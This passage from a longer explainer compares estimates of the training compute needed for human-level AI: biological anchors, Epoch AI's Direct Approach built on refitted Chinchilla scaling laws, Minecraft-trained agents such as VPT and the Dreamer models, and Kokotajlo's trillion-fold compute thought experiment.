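The median of the weighted distribution is near the medium-horizon estimate, around $10^{34}$ or $10^{35}$ FLOP. That is about 100 million times the training compute of Grok 4, before allowing for better algorithms since 2020. The exact median means little, because it depends heavily on how Cotra divided the weight among the three horizons. Moving most of the weight to the short horizon would make the median thousands of times lower, even with the same facts about brains and networks. Her forecast of dates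 needed further assumptions, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* leaves out the neural network and genome anchors. It assumes only that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI developers won't be much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence, so it doesn't need an estimate of $H$. But its result then depends on how much of evolution is counted. For a thousand generations of 10,000 people, its range is $10^{31}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP, roughly the same as Cotra's short and medium horizons.

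### Matching one second of thought

Dewey's shorter estimate, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), addresses the narrower question of how large a model would have to be to match anything a human brain can do in a single second. It draws heavily on Cotra's work, so the two estimates aren't independent.

Carlsmith estimated that the brain does $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP each second. Dewey allowed 10 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, so a model that does that much computation in one pass would have $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ parameters. To be cautious, he assumed that the brain does each task as well as a model of that size could after unlimited training. Developers with a limited budget do better to train a somewhat larger model for less time. Using the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, he calculated that the model should be 2 to 2.25 times as large, which gives $2 \times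 10^{12}$ to $2 \times 10^{16}$ parameters.

He meant this as an upper bound. Most tasks probably use only part of the brain, and far smaller networks had already matched people at recognizing images. He also thought one-second steps might be enough for longer thought, if a model can apply them repeatedly to its own earlier results. The one-second limit applies to each step of computation, and feedback on the steps can arrive much later.

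Dewey's range for the data was much wider, from $10^{12}$ to $10^{26}$ data points. The low end is for tasks with frequent, detailed feedback, such as predicting text, and the high end is for tasks where feedback is rare and poor. He approximates training compute as the number of parameters times the number of data points, which gives a range of $2 \times 10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{42}$ FLOP. His method has no $H$, but it runs into the same problem. His range spans 18 orders of magnitude, compared with 13 between Cotra's medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors.

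He expected that projects spending 1 to 100 billion dollars on compute could reach $10^{28}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP over the next 20 to 50 years. He concluded that there was a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all but the tasks that are hardest to train. His range spans a factor of a million, so it supports little more than this modest claim.

### What the later data ratio changes

Both estimates came before Hoffmann and colleagues found that training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. Dewey added a note in 2022 saying that he hadn't taken such results into account. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is about $120P^2$, which for his range of model sizes gives $5 \times 10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. The low end is the training compute of Grok 4. The range is ten orders of magnitude narrower than before only because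 it assumes feedback comes with every token.

For Cotra's model of $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the same rule gives about $10^{31}$ FLOP, which matches her short-horizon median. The match is a coincidence that comes from two offsetting differences. The newer ratio requires far more data points than she assumed, but each token takes much less compute to process than 32 subjective seconds of experience at $10^{16}$ FLOP per second.

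If her horizons stay the same but the model trains on twenty data points per parameter, it needs $6 \times 10^{15}$ data points, about 60 times the number implied by her medians. The totals rise to roughly $2 \times 10^{33}$, $2 \times 10^{36}$ and $2 \times 10^{39}$ FLOP. But researchers measured the ratio on text, and nobody knows whether it holds for data points that last hours or years. The ratio can vary even for text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which models trained on higher-quality data did best with fewer tokens per parameter.

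The newer scaling law could also lower the estimate, because a model smaller than the brain-based estimate might be enough. Suppose a human-level system needs the prediction error that Cotra's model would reach with $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ tokens. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with about a thirtieth of the parameters could reach the same error by training on five times as much data, using about a sixth of the compute. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. It also bases the required prediction error on a guess about the brain, although researchers can measure the error of language models directly.

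## From a language model's prediction error to human-like text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, based their estimate on the measured loss of language models instead of on the brain. Epoch AI, their employer at the time, calls this method the Direct Approach. It estimates how much training compute a model needs before an expert judge can no longer tell its writing from a person's. They argue that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates, so the estimate should be an upper limit on the compute that human-level work requires.

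### How a judge tells a model from a person

A language model's loss is also called the cross-entropy between human text and the model's predictions. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It has two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p$ stands for the true probabilities of human text and $q$ for the model's. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities.

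Suppose people continue a sentence with one of two words, equally often. The entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. A model that assigns the words probabilities of 57 and 43 percent has an average loss of 0.703 nats, so its KL divergence, the loss minus the entropy, is about 0.01 nats.

An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by $p/q$, the ratio of the two probabilities for that token. If a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by exactly the KL divergence. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which at 0.01 nats per token takes about

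$$\frac{\ln 9}{0.01} \approx 220\ \text{tokens},$$

or some 165 words. Barnett and Besiroglu's own formula gives 176 tokens, because it allows for the one time in ten that the judge stops at the wrong answer. They call the number of tokens a judge needs the model's k-performance.

Real tokens depend on the ones before them, so the evidence from each isn't independent. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by assuming that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which they admit is an approximation.

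The loss measures how fast evidence builds up only when a person wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the rate is the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. The two rates are nearly equal if the model's probabilities are close to the human ones everywhere, as in the two-word example, but they can differ enormously if the model occasionally writes something no person would. Even then, Pinsker's inequality implies that at 0.01 nats per token, no judge can sort the two kinds of text with 90 percent accuracy from fewer than 128 tokens.

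### From the excess loss to FLOP

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the constant $E$ should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The other two terms, for the model's limited size and limited data, then make up the KL divergence. If $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss allowed, the cheapest way to reach it is with

$$N = \left(\frac{A(\alpha+\beta)}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{B(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

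For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the constants printed in their paper, this gives $3.7 \times 10^{14}$ parameters and $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, the training compute is about $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, a million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

In 2024, Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted the same formula and got different constants. They didn't have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the 2022 paper's figures. Their constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With these, reaching an excess of 0.01 nats takes $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, about 200 times less than with the 2022 constants.

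The refit is probably better. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while their fitted formula implied about 70. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the software used for the 2022 fit stopped before reaching the best values. The original paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the estimate from $3 \times 10^{32}$ to $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP.

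### A text as long as a scientific paper

A couple of hundred tokens is a long paragraph. Epoch AI wanted a task that would transform the economy if machines could do it cheaply, so it chose scientific research and used the length of a paper as a guide. It puts an average paper at 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. For an ideal judge to need that many tokens to tell the model's text from a human's, the excess loss has to fall to 0.0004 nats per token. This would take $8 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP with the 2022 constants, which is more than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, and $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP with the refit.

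No person is an ideal judge, though. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people draw the same conclusions from the evidence as an ideal judge, but more slowly by a constant "slowdown factor". This is equivalent to assuming that people notice only a fixed fraction of the evidence. Epoch AI's median for the factor is 53. At that value, a person needs 53 times as many tokens as the ideal judge, so a model can have 53 times the excess loss and still pass.

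| Constants | $E$ | Excess of 0.01 nats | Paper, ideal judge | Paper, human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | $6 \times 10^{32}$ | $8 \times 10^{41}$ | $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| The same, before rounding | 1.6934 | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | $4 \times 10^{41}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2 \times 10^{38}$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |
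| 2024 refit with five outliers included | 1.89 | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | $5 \times 10^{27}$ |

The last three columns give training compute in FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The bottom row includes five of the 245 runs that the refit normally leaves out because they had very little data for their size and unusually high losses. Including them lowers every estimate by another factor of ten or more. With a human judge, the estimates in the table range from about 10 to about 10,000 times the training compute of Grok 4.

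### Why small changes in the constants matter so much

The compute required grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-(1/\alpha + 1/\beta)}$ as the excess loss $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With the printed constants, $1/\alpha + 1/\beta$ is about 6.5, so halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the refit, the sum is 5.6, and halving takes about 50 times the compute. A small error in either exponent therefore compounds over the extrapolation, which is very long, since even the refit's $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP is five million times what Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

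The entropy of text, $E$, is a worse problem because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers measure only the total loss and infer $E$ from how the curve flattens. The two fits disagree about $E$ by 0.12 nats, which is twelve times the excess of 0.01 used in the calculation. With the 2022 constants, a model reaches that excess at a loss of about 1.70, but under the refit no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.82. The refit's standard error for $E$ is 0.03, and its loss values come from the colours in the figure, which can be read only to within about 0.01.

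$E$ is the loss at which one kind of model, trained in one way, appears to stop improving, and it might not be the entropy of text. If the true entropy were 0.05 nats lower, an ideal judge would never need more than about 44 tokens to tell the model's text from human text, whatever the model's size.

More careful fitting may not settle this. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the standard way to four sets of training runs, including the ones from the 2024 reconstruction, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, a much shorter extrapolation than the Direct Approach makes. At that distance, the compute needed for a given loss differed between the most extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The true ranges may be wider, because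 the search could have missed more extreme curves.

The shape of the formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines features of the Hoffmann et al. and Kaplan et al. laws. It cut the error of the most distant predictions about sixfold when fitted to an L-shaped subset of one collection of runs, but hardly improved them when fitted to the full collection.

### Epoch's distribution

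Epoch AI asked its own staff to estimate the two numbers that nobody had measured. Their answers gave an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length of text over which the model has to pass as human. The middle 70 percent of the distribution for the slowdown factor ran from about 10 to 290.

With the printed constants, the interval for length alone spreads the compute requirement over 13 orders of magnitude, and the range for the slowdown factor spreads it over nearly 10. Epoch AI also varied the constants, giving $\alpha$ and $\beta$ a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Shifting only $\beta$ by one standard deviation either way puts the compute for an excess of 0.01 nats between $10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP. Varying the constants this way probably overstates the uncertainty from the fit. A different $\beta$ matches the observed losses only if $B$ changes with it,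 as it did in the refit, but Epoch AI seems, from its description, to have drawn each constant separately.

The central values of these inputs, a text of about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53, give roughly $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Epoch AI then made two adjustments. The first lowers the probability of requirements close to what training runs had already reached, for the same reason as Cotra's cut-off. The second, added in July 2023, accounts for the result being an upper limit. It reduces the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and $10^{25}$ FLOP to five sevenths of its original value, which brings $3 \times 10^{34}$ down to about $5 \times 10^{31}$. The fraction reflects Epoch AI's judgment that the limit was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models of this general type remain the main approach.

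The slowdown factor is the easiest of these inputs to improve. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to judge, quickly and with well-calibrated confidence, whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the test on different kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant. Epoch AI called it perhaps its most subjective input, because it had no reliable data on how fast trained judges are.

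The method makes a prediction that such an experiment could check. A model trained with Grok 4's compute, in the best way known in 2022, would have an excess loss of 0.085 nats by the printed constants or 0.047 by the refit. With a slowdown of 53, a person would need about 1,000 or 1,900 words, respectively, to recognize its writing as a model's. The test would need a model trained only to predict text, because companies train their released models further to be useful assistants rather than to sound like a random web page.

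Epoch AI hasn't withdrawn the estimate. The model's page still gives the 2022 exponents, and its change log ends in March 2024, a month before the refit appeared. (The page also gives $A$ as 306 rather than 406.4, which would lower the results by a little more than half.) The model's default settings gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, though Epoch AI warned that they weren't the authors' considered view. At least one of the two authors expects a much later arrival. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) puts Besiroglu's expectation at 2045 or later.

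### Is it really an upper limit?

The estimate is arguably an upper limit because passing as human is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program can beat every living person while playing moves that are obviously not human. Matching human text also requires a model to reproduce the writing habits of all kinds of people, such as chemists, lawyers and teenagers, down to their spelling mistakes, which no skilled person could do. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because it depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

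The weak point is the inference from indistinguishable text to competence. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if a model were worse than people at the task, a judge could use its mistakes to identify it. This holds if the model matches human text perfectly, but the method allows a small average error per token, and the average can be small even when the error is large at one point in the text.

Suppose a paper depends on one crucial step that human authors always get right. A model writes everything else exactly as they would but gets this step right only one time in nine. Its extra loss is $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, for the whole paper. Over 5,600 tokens, that is 0.0004 nats per token, which is what the paper-length standard allows for an ideal judge. The model therefore meets the standard even though eight in nine of its papers get the crucial step wrong. A judge who read those papers would spot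 the error immediately, but the loss measures only how quickly the judge recognizes human papers.

Requiring the model to pass over a longer text reduces the problem. If it had to pass over 222,000 tokens, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it could fail at the crucial step in only about 5 percent of papers. With the 2022 constants, though, meeting that requirement takes ten more orders of magnitude of compute.

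Allowing for human judges makes the problem worse. A slowdown of 53 raises the permitted error to about 117 nats per paper, enough for more than 160 crucial steps that the model gets right only half the time. The result is still a safe upper limit if the errors people overlook are harmless, such as slightly odd word frequencies, but not if they overlook a flawed proof. Barnett and Besiroglu give the judge tools and unlimited time, which would catch more of the serious errors, but a stronger judge also has a smaller slowdown factor. The argument is therefore most convincing towards the ideal-judge column of the table, where the requirements are so large that the limit is not very informative.

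### What the text leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues' law describes average error on a broad mixture of text, most of it from the internet. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) stresses that such laws apply only to the kind of data researchers fitted them to. If 1 percent of a mixture is scientific writing, a model with an average excess error of 0.01 nats could have an excess of 1 nat on the science and be perfect on everything else. An ideal judge would then recognize the model's papers within about two tokens. Training on more web pages can lower the average error without making the model better at science. Epoch AI cites this mismatch as a reason to treat its own inputs as highly speculative.

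Published text also tends to leave out most of the work behind it, such as failed attempts, conversations and weeks spent repairing equipment. A model that had learned to write perfect papers could invent plausible measurements, and a reader with only the text couldn't tell. Software is a better case for the method because the text is itself the product. Programs that match human ones in every relevant respect must also compile and run.

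Ability may be easier to predict from compute without predicting loss first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared predicting benchmark scores straight from training compute with predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The one-step method extrapolated better because errors compound across the two steps. They tested only existing benchmarks, which are much easier to score than years of research, but the Direct Approach uses the same two steps and has only a theoretical argument for the second.

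Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. It rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. Suppose a model trained on text finds a correct solution once in a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning can make such solutions common by strengthening whatever led to them, without improving the model's predictions of human text. Those predictions may even get worse, since the model moves away from the human habits it first learned. Epoch AI acknowledged that there may be more efficient ways to automate reasoning than training large models to emulate people. For a system trained in this way, the compute needed depends on how many attempts it has to make and how much compute each attempt uses, including the compute for running the environment it acts in.

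## Training agents in simulated worlds such as Minecraft

Animals became intelligent in a world that rewarded intelligence, and some researchers expect that an artificial agent could do the same in a simulated world. An agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and gets rewards. To do well in a rich enough world, it would have to learn to see, remember, plan and perhaps communicate, without anyone designing separate training for each skill. Cannell calls this more or less DeepMind's traditional approach, and expects it to produce animal-like intelligence before human-like intelligence.

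The compute it takes is

$$C = (a + e) \times s \times n \times g.$$

Here $a$ is the FLOP each agent uses per step, $e$ is the FLOP the environment uses per agent per step, $s$ is the number of steps in a lifetime, $n$ is the number of agents in each generation, and $g$ is the number of generations.

If each step lasts one second, a brain-sized agent uses $a = 10^{15}$ FLOP per step and lives for $s = 10^9$ steps, so one lifetime takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, the same as the lifetime anchor. Suppose engineers run 1,000 such agents for a full lifetime each, keep the designs that learned best, vary them, and repeat this for 1,000 rounds. If simulating the environment takes almost no compute, the total is $10^{30}$ FLOP, or 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4.

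| Agent's FLOP/s | Length of life | Agents per generation | Generations | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 32 years | 1 | 1 | $10^{24}$ |
| $10^{15}$ | 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |
| $10^{13}$ | 32 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10^{28}$ |
| $10^{15}$ | 32 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10^{30}$ |
| $10^{17}$ | 32 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10^{32}$ |
| $10^{15}$ | 32 years | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $10^{35}$ |

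The total varies by four orders of magnitude across Carlsmith's range for the brain. The number of lifetimes simulated could change the total even more, and there is much less evidence about that number. A thousand generations of a thousand agents is only an illustration. Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or about 250,000 generations. Simulating that many generations with 1,000 agents in each would take $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. Engineers who select for intelligence could need fewer generations, but nobody knows how many fewer.

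Generations also have to run one after another. A thousand lifetimes of 32 years would take 32,000 years at human speed. To finish in a year, engineers would have to fit each lifetime into about nine hours, running both the agents and their world 32,000 times faster than real time. Adding agents to a generation doesn't lengthen the training, because they can all run at once on separate hardware.

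### What Minecraft systems have used and achieved

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up blocks and craft them into tools in a randomly generated, almost unlimited world. Researchers often test whether an agent can get a diamond. To do so, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron to make an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

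OpenAI first trained VPT (2022) on videos of people playing Minecraft. It gathered about 270,000 hours of video from the internet and kept the 70,000 or so that showed the ordinary game clearly. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI paid contractors 20 dollars an hour to play while it recorded their actions. It used about 2,000 hours of their play to train one network to infer the actions from the video. That network then labelled the internet videos, and OpenAI used them to train another network to predict what a player would do next.

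The network went through the 70,000 hours of play, or eight years' worth, 30 times. Cannell puts this training at $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, report that VPT used 720 GPUs for nine days. At $10^{14}$ FLOP/s per GPU, that is $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, close to Cannell's figure.

OpenAI then trained a version of the network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It played 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years in all, and learned to obtain diamonds. This required a penalty for departing from the behavior it had copied from people. Without the penalty, the agent never progressed beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

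DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues built, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. One part, the world model, learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. Another part estimates how good the predicted outcomes are, and a third learns to choose actions that lead to the best ones. The system can therefore practise on predicted 16-step sequences as well as learn from what happens in the game.

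Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or 58 days of play. Training took nine days on one A100 chip, or at most about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which is about 200 times less than VPT. This comparison overstates DreamerV3's advantage, because it used a simpler set of actions than a mouse and keyboard and a setting that made blocks easier to break. Finding a diamond at some point in training is also an easier test than finding one reliably.

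In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave the next version, Dreamer 4, a different task. It had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded contractor play without playing the game during training, as a robot might have to learn before anyone lets it move. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own predictions.

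In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and got diamonds in 0.7 percent. Before reinforcement learning, VPT's agent mostly got no further than sticks, despite having 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. At peak speed, that many chips do $10^{22}$ to $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP a day.

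Agents based on language models start with knowledge learned from text. Voyager (2023) used GPT-4 to write small programs that played Minecraft, and it progressed about as far through the game's sequence of tools as DreamerV3. It relied on Minecraft-specific software to turn commands into the detailed movements that VPT had to learn. Training GPT-4 took 400 times as much compute as training VPT, though almost none of it was for Minecraft.

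General knowledge doesn't replace knowledge of the game, at least for a small model. The Dreamer 4 tests included an agent built on Gemma 3, which Google had trained on text and images with far more compute and data than the other models in the tests. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes. Imitation worked better when the network had first learned to predict Minecraft video.

| System | Experience | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
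|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 8 years of video, then 27 years of play | $5 \times 10^{22}$ for the video | diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | 58 days of play | at most $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ | every agent found a diamond, with simpler controls |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | up to $4 \times 10^{22}$ per day of training | diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |
| Voyager | text, through GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4 | tools at about DreamerV3's level |

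These systems show that an agent can learn one long task in one game with little compute, but not how the compute needed grows as an agent becomes more general. In the formula's terms, DreamerV3 is a single agent that uses about $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second of play and lives for 58 days. Reaching $10^{30}$ FLOP would take an agent that uses about 20 times as much compute per second, a life 200 times as long and a million lives. Most of the gap comes from the number of lives, which these experiments provide no evidence about.

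### Whether the world stays cheap

The $10^{30}$ figure leaves out the compute needed to run the environment, but this makes almost no difference for an ordinary game and a brain-sized agent. Ahuja and Schmidt's figure for Minecraft implies that one copy uses a few times $10^{11}$ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the agent uses. If several agents share a copy, the environment uses even less compute per agent.

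Running the game takes a larger share of the compute for the small agents that exist now. By Cannell's figures, VPT needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s to play in real time, and the game adds a noticeable fraction to that. When OpenAI trained VPT by reinforcement learning, it used 80 GPUs to adjust the network and 56,719 CPUs, mostly to run the game. This came to about 35 CPU-hours for every hour of play.

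If each CPU can do several times $10^{10}$ FLOP/s, the CPUs together had roughly as much arithmetic capacity as the GPUs. A FLOP count may also understate the computing resources a game needs, because games spend much of their time following rules and looking things up, which a GPU's arithmetic capacity does little to speed up.

A learned world is much more expensive. Dreamer 4's world model can stand in for Minecraft, predicting each new frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. The part that does this has 1.6 billion parameters, represents a frame as 256 tokens and makes four passes to produce each one. At 20 frames a second, the cost is at least

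$$2 \times 1.6 \times 10^{9} \times 256 \times 4 \times 20 \approx 7 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

more than 100 times what the real game takes. In practice, it fully occupies an H100 chip, which has a peak rate of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Beside a separate brain-sized agent, such a world would add between 7 and 100 percent to the total.

In Dreamer 4, the agent is a small addition to the world model. The same network predicts the world and supplies the agent's information about it, and only the small added parts learn during practice. Nearly all the compute therefore goes to the world model, but much of that compute also serves the agent's perception and memory, so the distinction between $a$ and $e$ stops being useful for a system like this.

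More varied worlds take even more compute to simulate. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates many kinds of scenes that a user can move around in, and its SIMA 2 (2025), an agent built on the Gemini language model, has acted in some of them. Hafner and colleagues say that models like Genie 3 often need many GPUs to run a single scene in real time. If a world needed ten chips running near $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, it would use ten times as much compute as a brain-sized agent, and the total would rise from $10^{30}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. This elevenfold increase is still small compared with the uncertainty about the number of lifetimes.

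Quality is a bigger problem for learned worlds than compute. When people tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's version of Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat, they could complete 14. The best earlier model managed 5, partly because it kept adding structures that the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4's world model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, so an agent can't learn the long-term consequences of its actions there. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change by themselves. In Genie 3, users can only move the camera and press one general "interact" button.

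Learned worlds have the advantage of needing few records of people's actions. Dreamer 4 trained on all 2,541 hours of video but had the players' actions for only 100 of them. By one measure of image quality, it predicted the results of actions as well as a model trained with all the actions, and by another it got 85 percent of the benefit of having them all. If this extends beyond Minecraft, developers could build worlds from ordinary internet video, which rarely comes with a record of anyone's actions.

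### Is Minecraft rich enough?

Cannell thinks that Minecraft with many players may already be complex enough to produce general intelligence, even though it looks like a toy. If agents do need more realistic physics, he argues, simulating it would still take much less compute than running the agents, because the computer only has to work out in detail what some agent can observe. He is probably right about the compute if the agents are brain-sized. There are two main objections to his view that such a world may be complex enough.

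People learn most of what they know from other people, who learned it from earlier generations, and language models get much of this knowledge from text. Agents that start with only a game would lack this knowledge and have to invent language and build up a culture. A critic of Cannell's view accepted that Minecraft could work in principle, but said the same of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, which also supplies none of this knowledge.

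If agents had to repeat human cultural history, the total could reach $10^{36}$ FLOP, the computation done by human brains over three million years. That is a million times the $10^{30}$ FLOP in the example. Perhaps most of that history was unnecessary, but no simulated agents have developed a language anything like a human one, so there is little basis for a lower estimate.

Cannell replies that engineers would teach the agents. A child learns to talk by living among adults who talk, and he suggests raising a simulated child the same way. Perhaps a thousand volunteers, each contributing a couple of weeks, could provide ten years of conversation. He thinks researchers haven't done this partly because nobody has bothered, and partly because existing systems might not learn fast enough from so little conversation.

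His plan works for one childhood but not for a million, which would take a billion volunteers. Engineers could reserve the human teachers for the most promising agents, or have language models play the adults. This would add little compute, since GPT-3 can talk at human speed using a thousandth of the compute a brain-sized agent needs. But the agents would then be learning from human text, and the estimate would no longer apply to developing intelligence through experience of the world alone.

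The other objection is that a game has far less variety than the real world. An agent learns only what is useful in its world, and DreamerV3 completed Minecraft's main sequence of tools in 58 days. An agent that lived there for 30 years would soon run out of new problems unless other agents kept creating them. Competing agents might do this, since each poses harder problems for its rivals as it learns, but they might also settle into a few strategies that work well only in Minecraft.

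Experiments in Minecraft suggest that a model can partly apply what it learns about actions in one region to another, but only if it has seen video of the other region. Hafner and colleagues gave one version of Dreamer 4 the players' actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and unlabelled video of its two other regions, which look very different. The model predicted the effects of actions in those regions with about three quarters of the accuracy it could have had. When they left out the video of one of them, an underworld full of lava, its predictions there were poor.

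VPT had trouble with a much smaller change than the one from Minecraft to an office job. OpenAI trained versions with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest was best at predicting the internet videos, but the smallest played best at first in OpenAI's own copy of the game. OpenAI suspects that the larger models had fitted too closely to how the videos looked. After some training on play from that copy, the largest model did best. The larger models may therefore have learned more that was useful, but needed training in the new setting before they could use it.

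### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, fixes the amount of compute and asks what people could build with it, rather than estimating how much they would need. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with enough extra memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then have five years to build what they can with the ideas of 2020. A project like AlphaStar, which actually used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, could use $10^{35}$.

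Kokotajlo then asks how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020, which amounts to asking whether $10^{35}$ FLOP is enough with that year's algorithms. Cotra's median estimate is close to $10^{35}$, so her answer would be about 50 percent. Kokotajlo's answer is 90 percent, and he says it would be 99 percent if he relied only on his own reasoning. He describes five projects to explain why.

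Of Kokotajlo's hypothetical systems, OmegaStar is the closest to training agents in games. It is a version of AlphaStar, which had about $10^8$ parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar would be ten million times larger, with about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Kokotajlo estimates that it would need at most $10^{30}$ FLOP to match AlphaStar at *StarCraft*. He would then train it on all 30,000 or so games in the online store Steam, switching between them so that it doesn't forget any. He hopes that a network this large would find skills that work across many games. He would also train it to predict text and video and have it talk to billions of people online.

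He estimates that training on the games would take $10^{34}$ FLOP, though 30,000 times $10^{30}$ is $3 \times 10^{34}$. Running the games would add only about $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the total, if OmegaStar spent AlphaStar's 400,000 years on each game and each took $10^{12}$ FLOP/s to run.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has $10^{17}$ parameters and learns from as many pieces of text, audio and video. People write a library of prompts for it, each of which does one small job, such as breaking a question into parts or checking a claim. They combine these into large "bureaucracies", in which some calls to the model hand out work to others. Finally, they evolve the bureaucracies. Kokotajlo runs 50,000 of them for $10^8$ calls each, keeps the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations, at a cost of

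$$50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 10^{8} \times 6 \times 10^{17} = 1.5 \times 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A reader found two mistakes in this calculation. The 6 should be a 2, because the search only runs the model rather than training it. The calculation also assumes one token per call, but a useful call takes many. With 1,000 tokens per call, the search needs $5 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP, hundreds of times the budget. The search could still fit within the budget if it used fewer bureaucracies or generations, but Kokotajlo doesn't show how many are enough.

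The proposed Crystal Nights project, named after a short story, would rerun evolution in a virtual world the size of a planet. Cotra's estimate for evolution is $10^{41}$ FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times as efficient as nature to run on $10^{35}$ FLOP. It would start with large-brained land animals and remove the extra energy needed for a big brain. Animals might come back to life after dying, or pass what they had learned directly to their young. The world could also reward intelligence more than nature does, for example with stones that give food to animals that solve puzzles.

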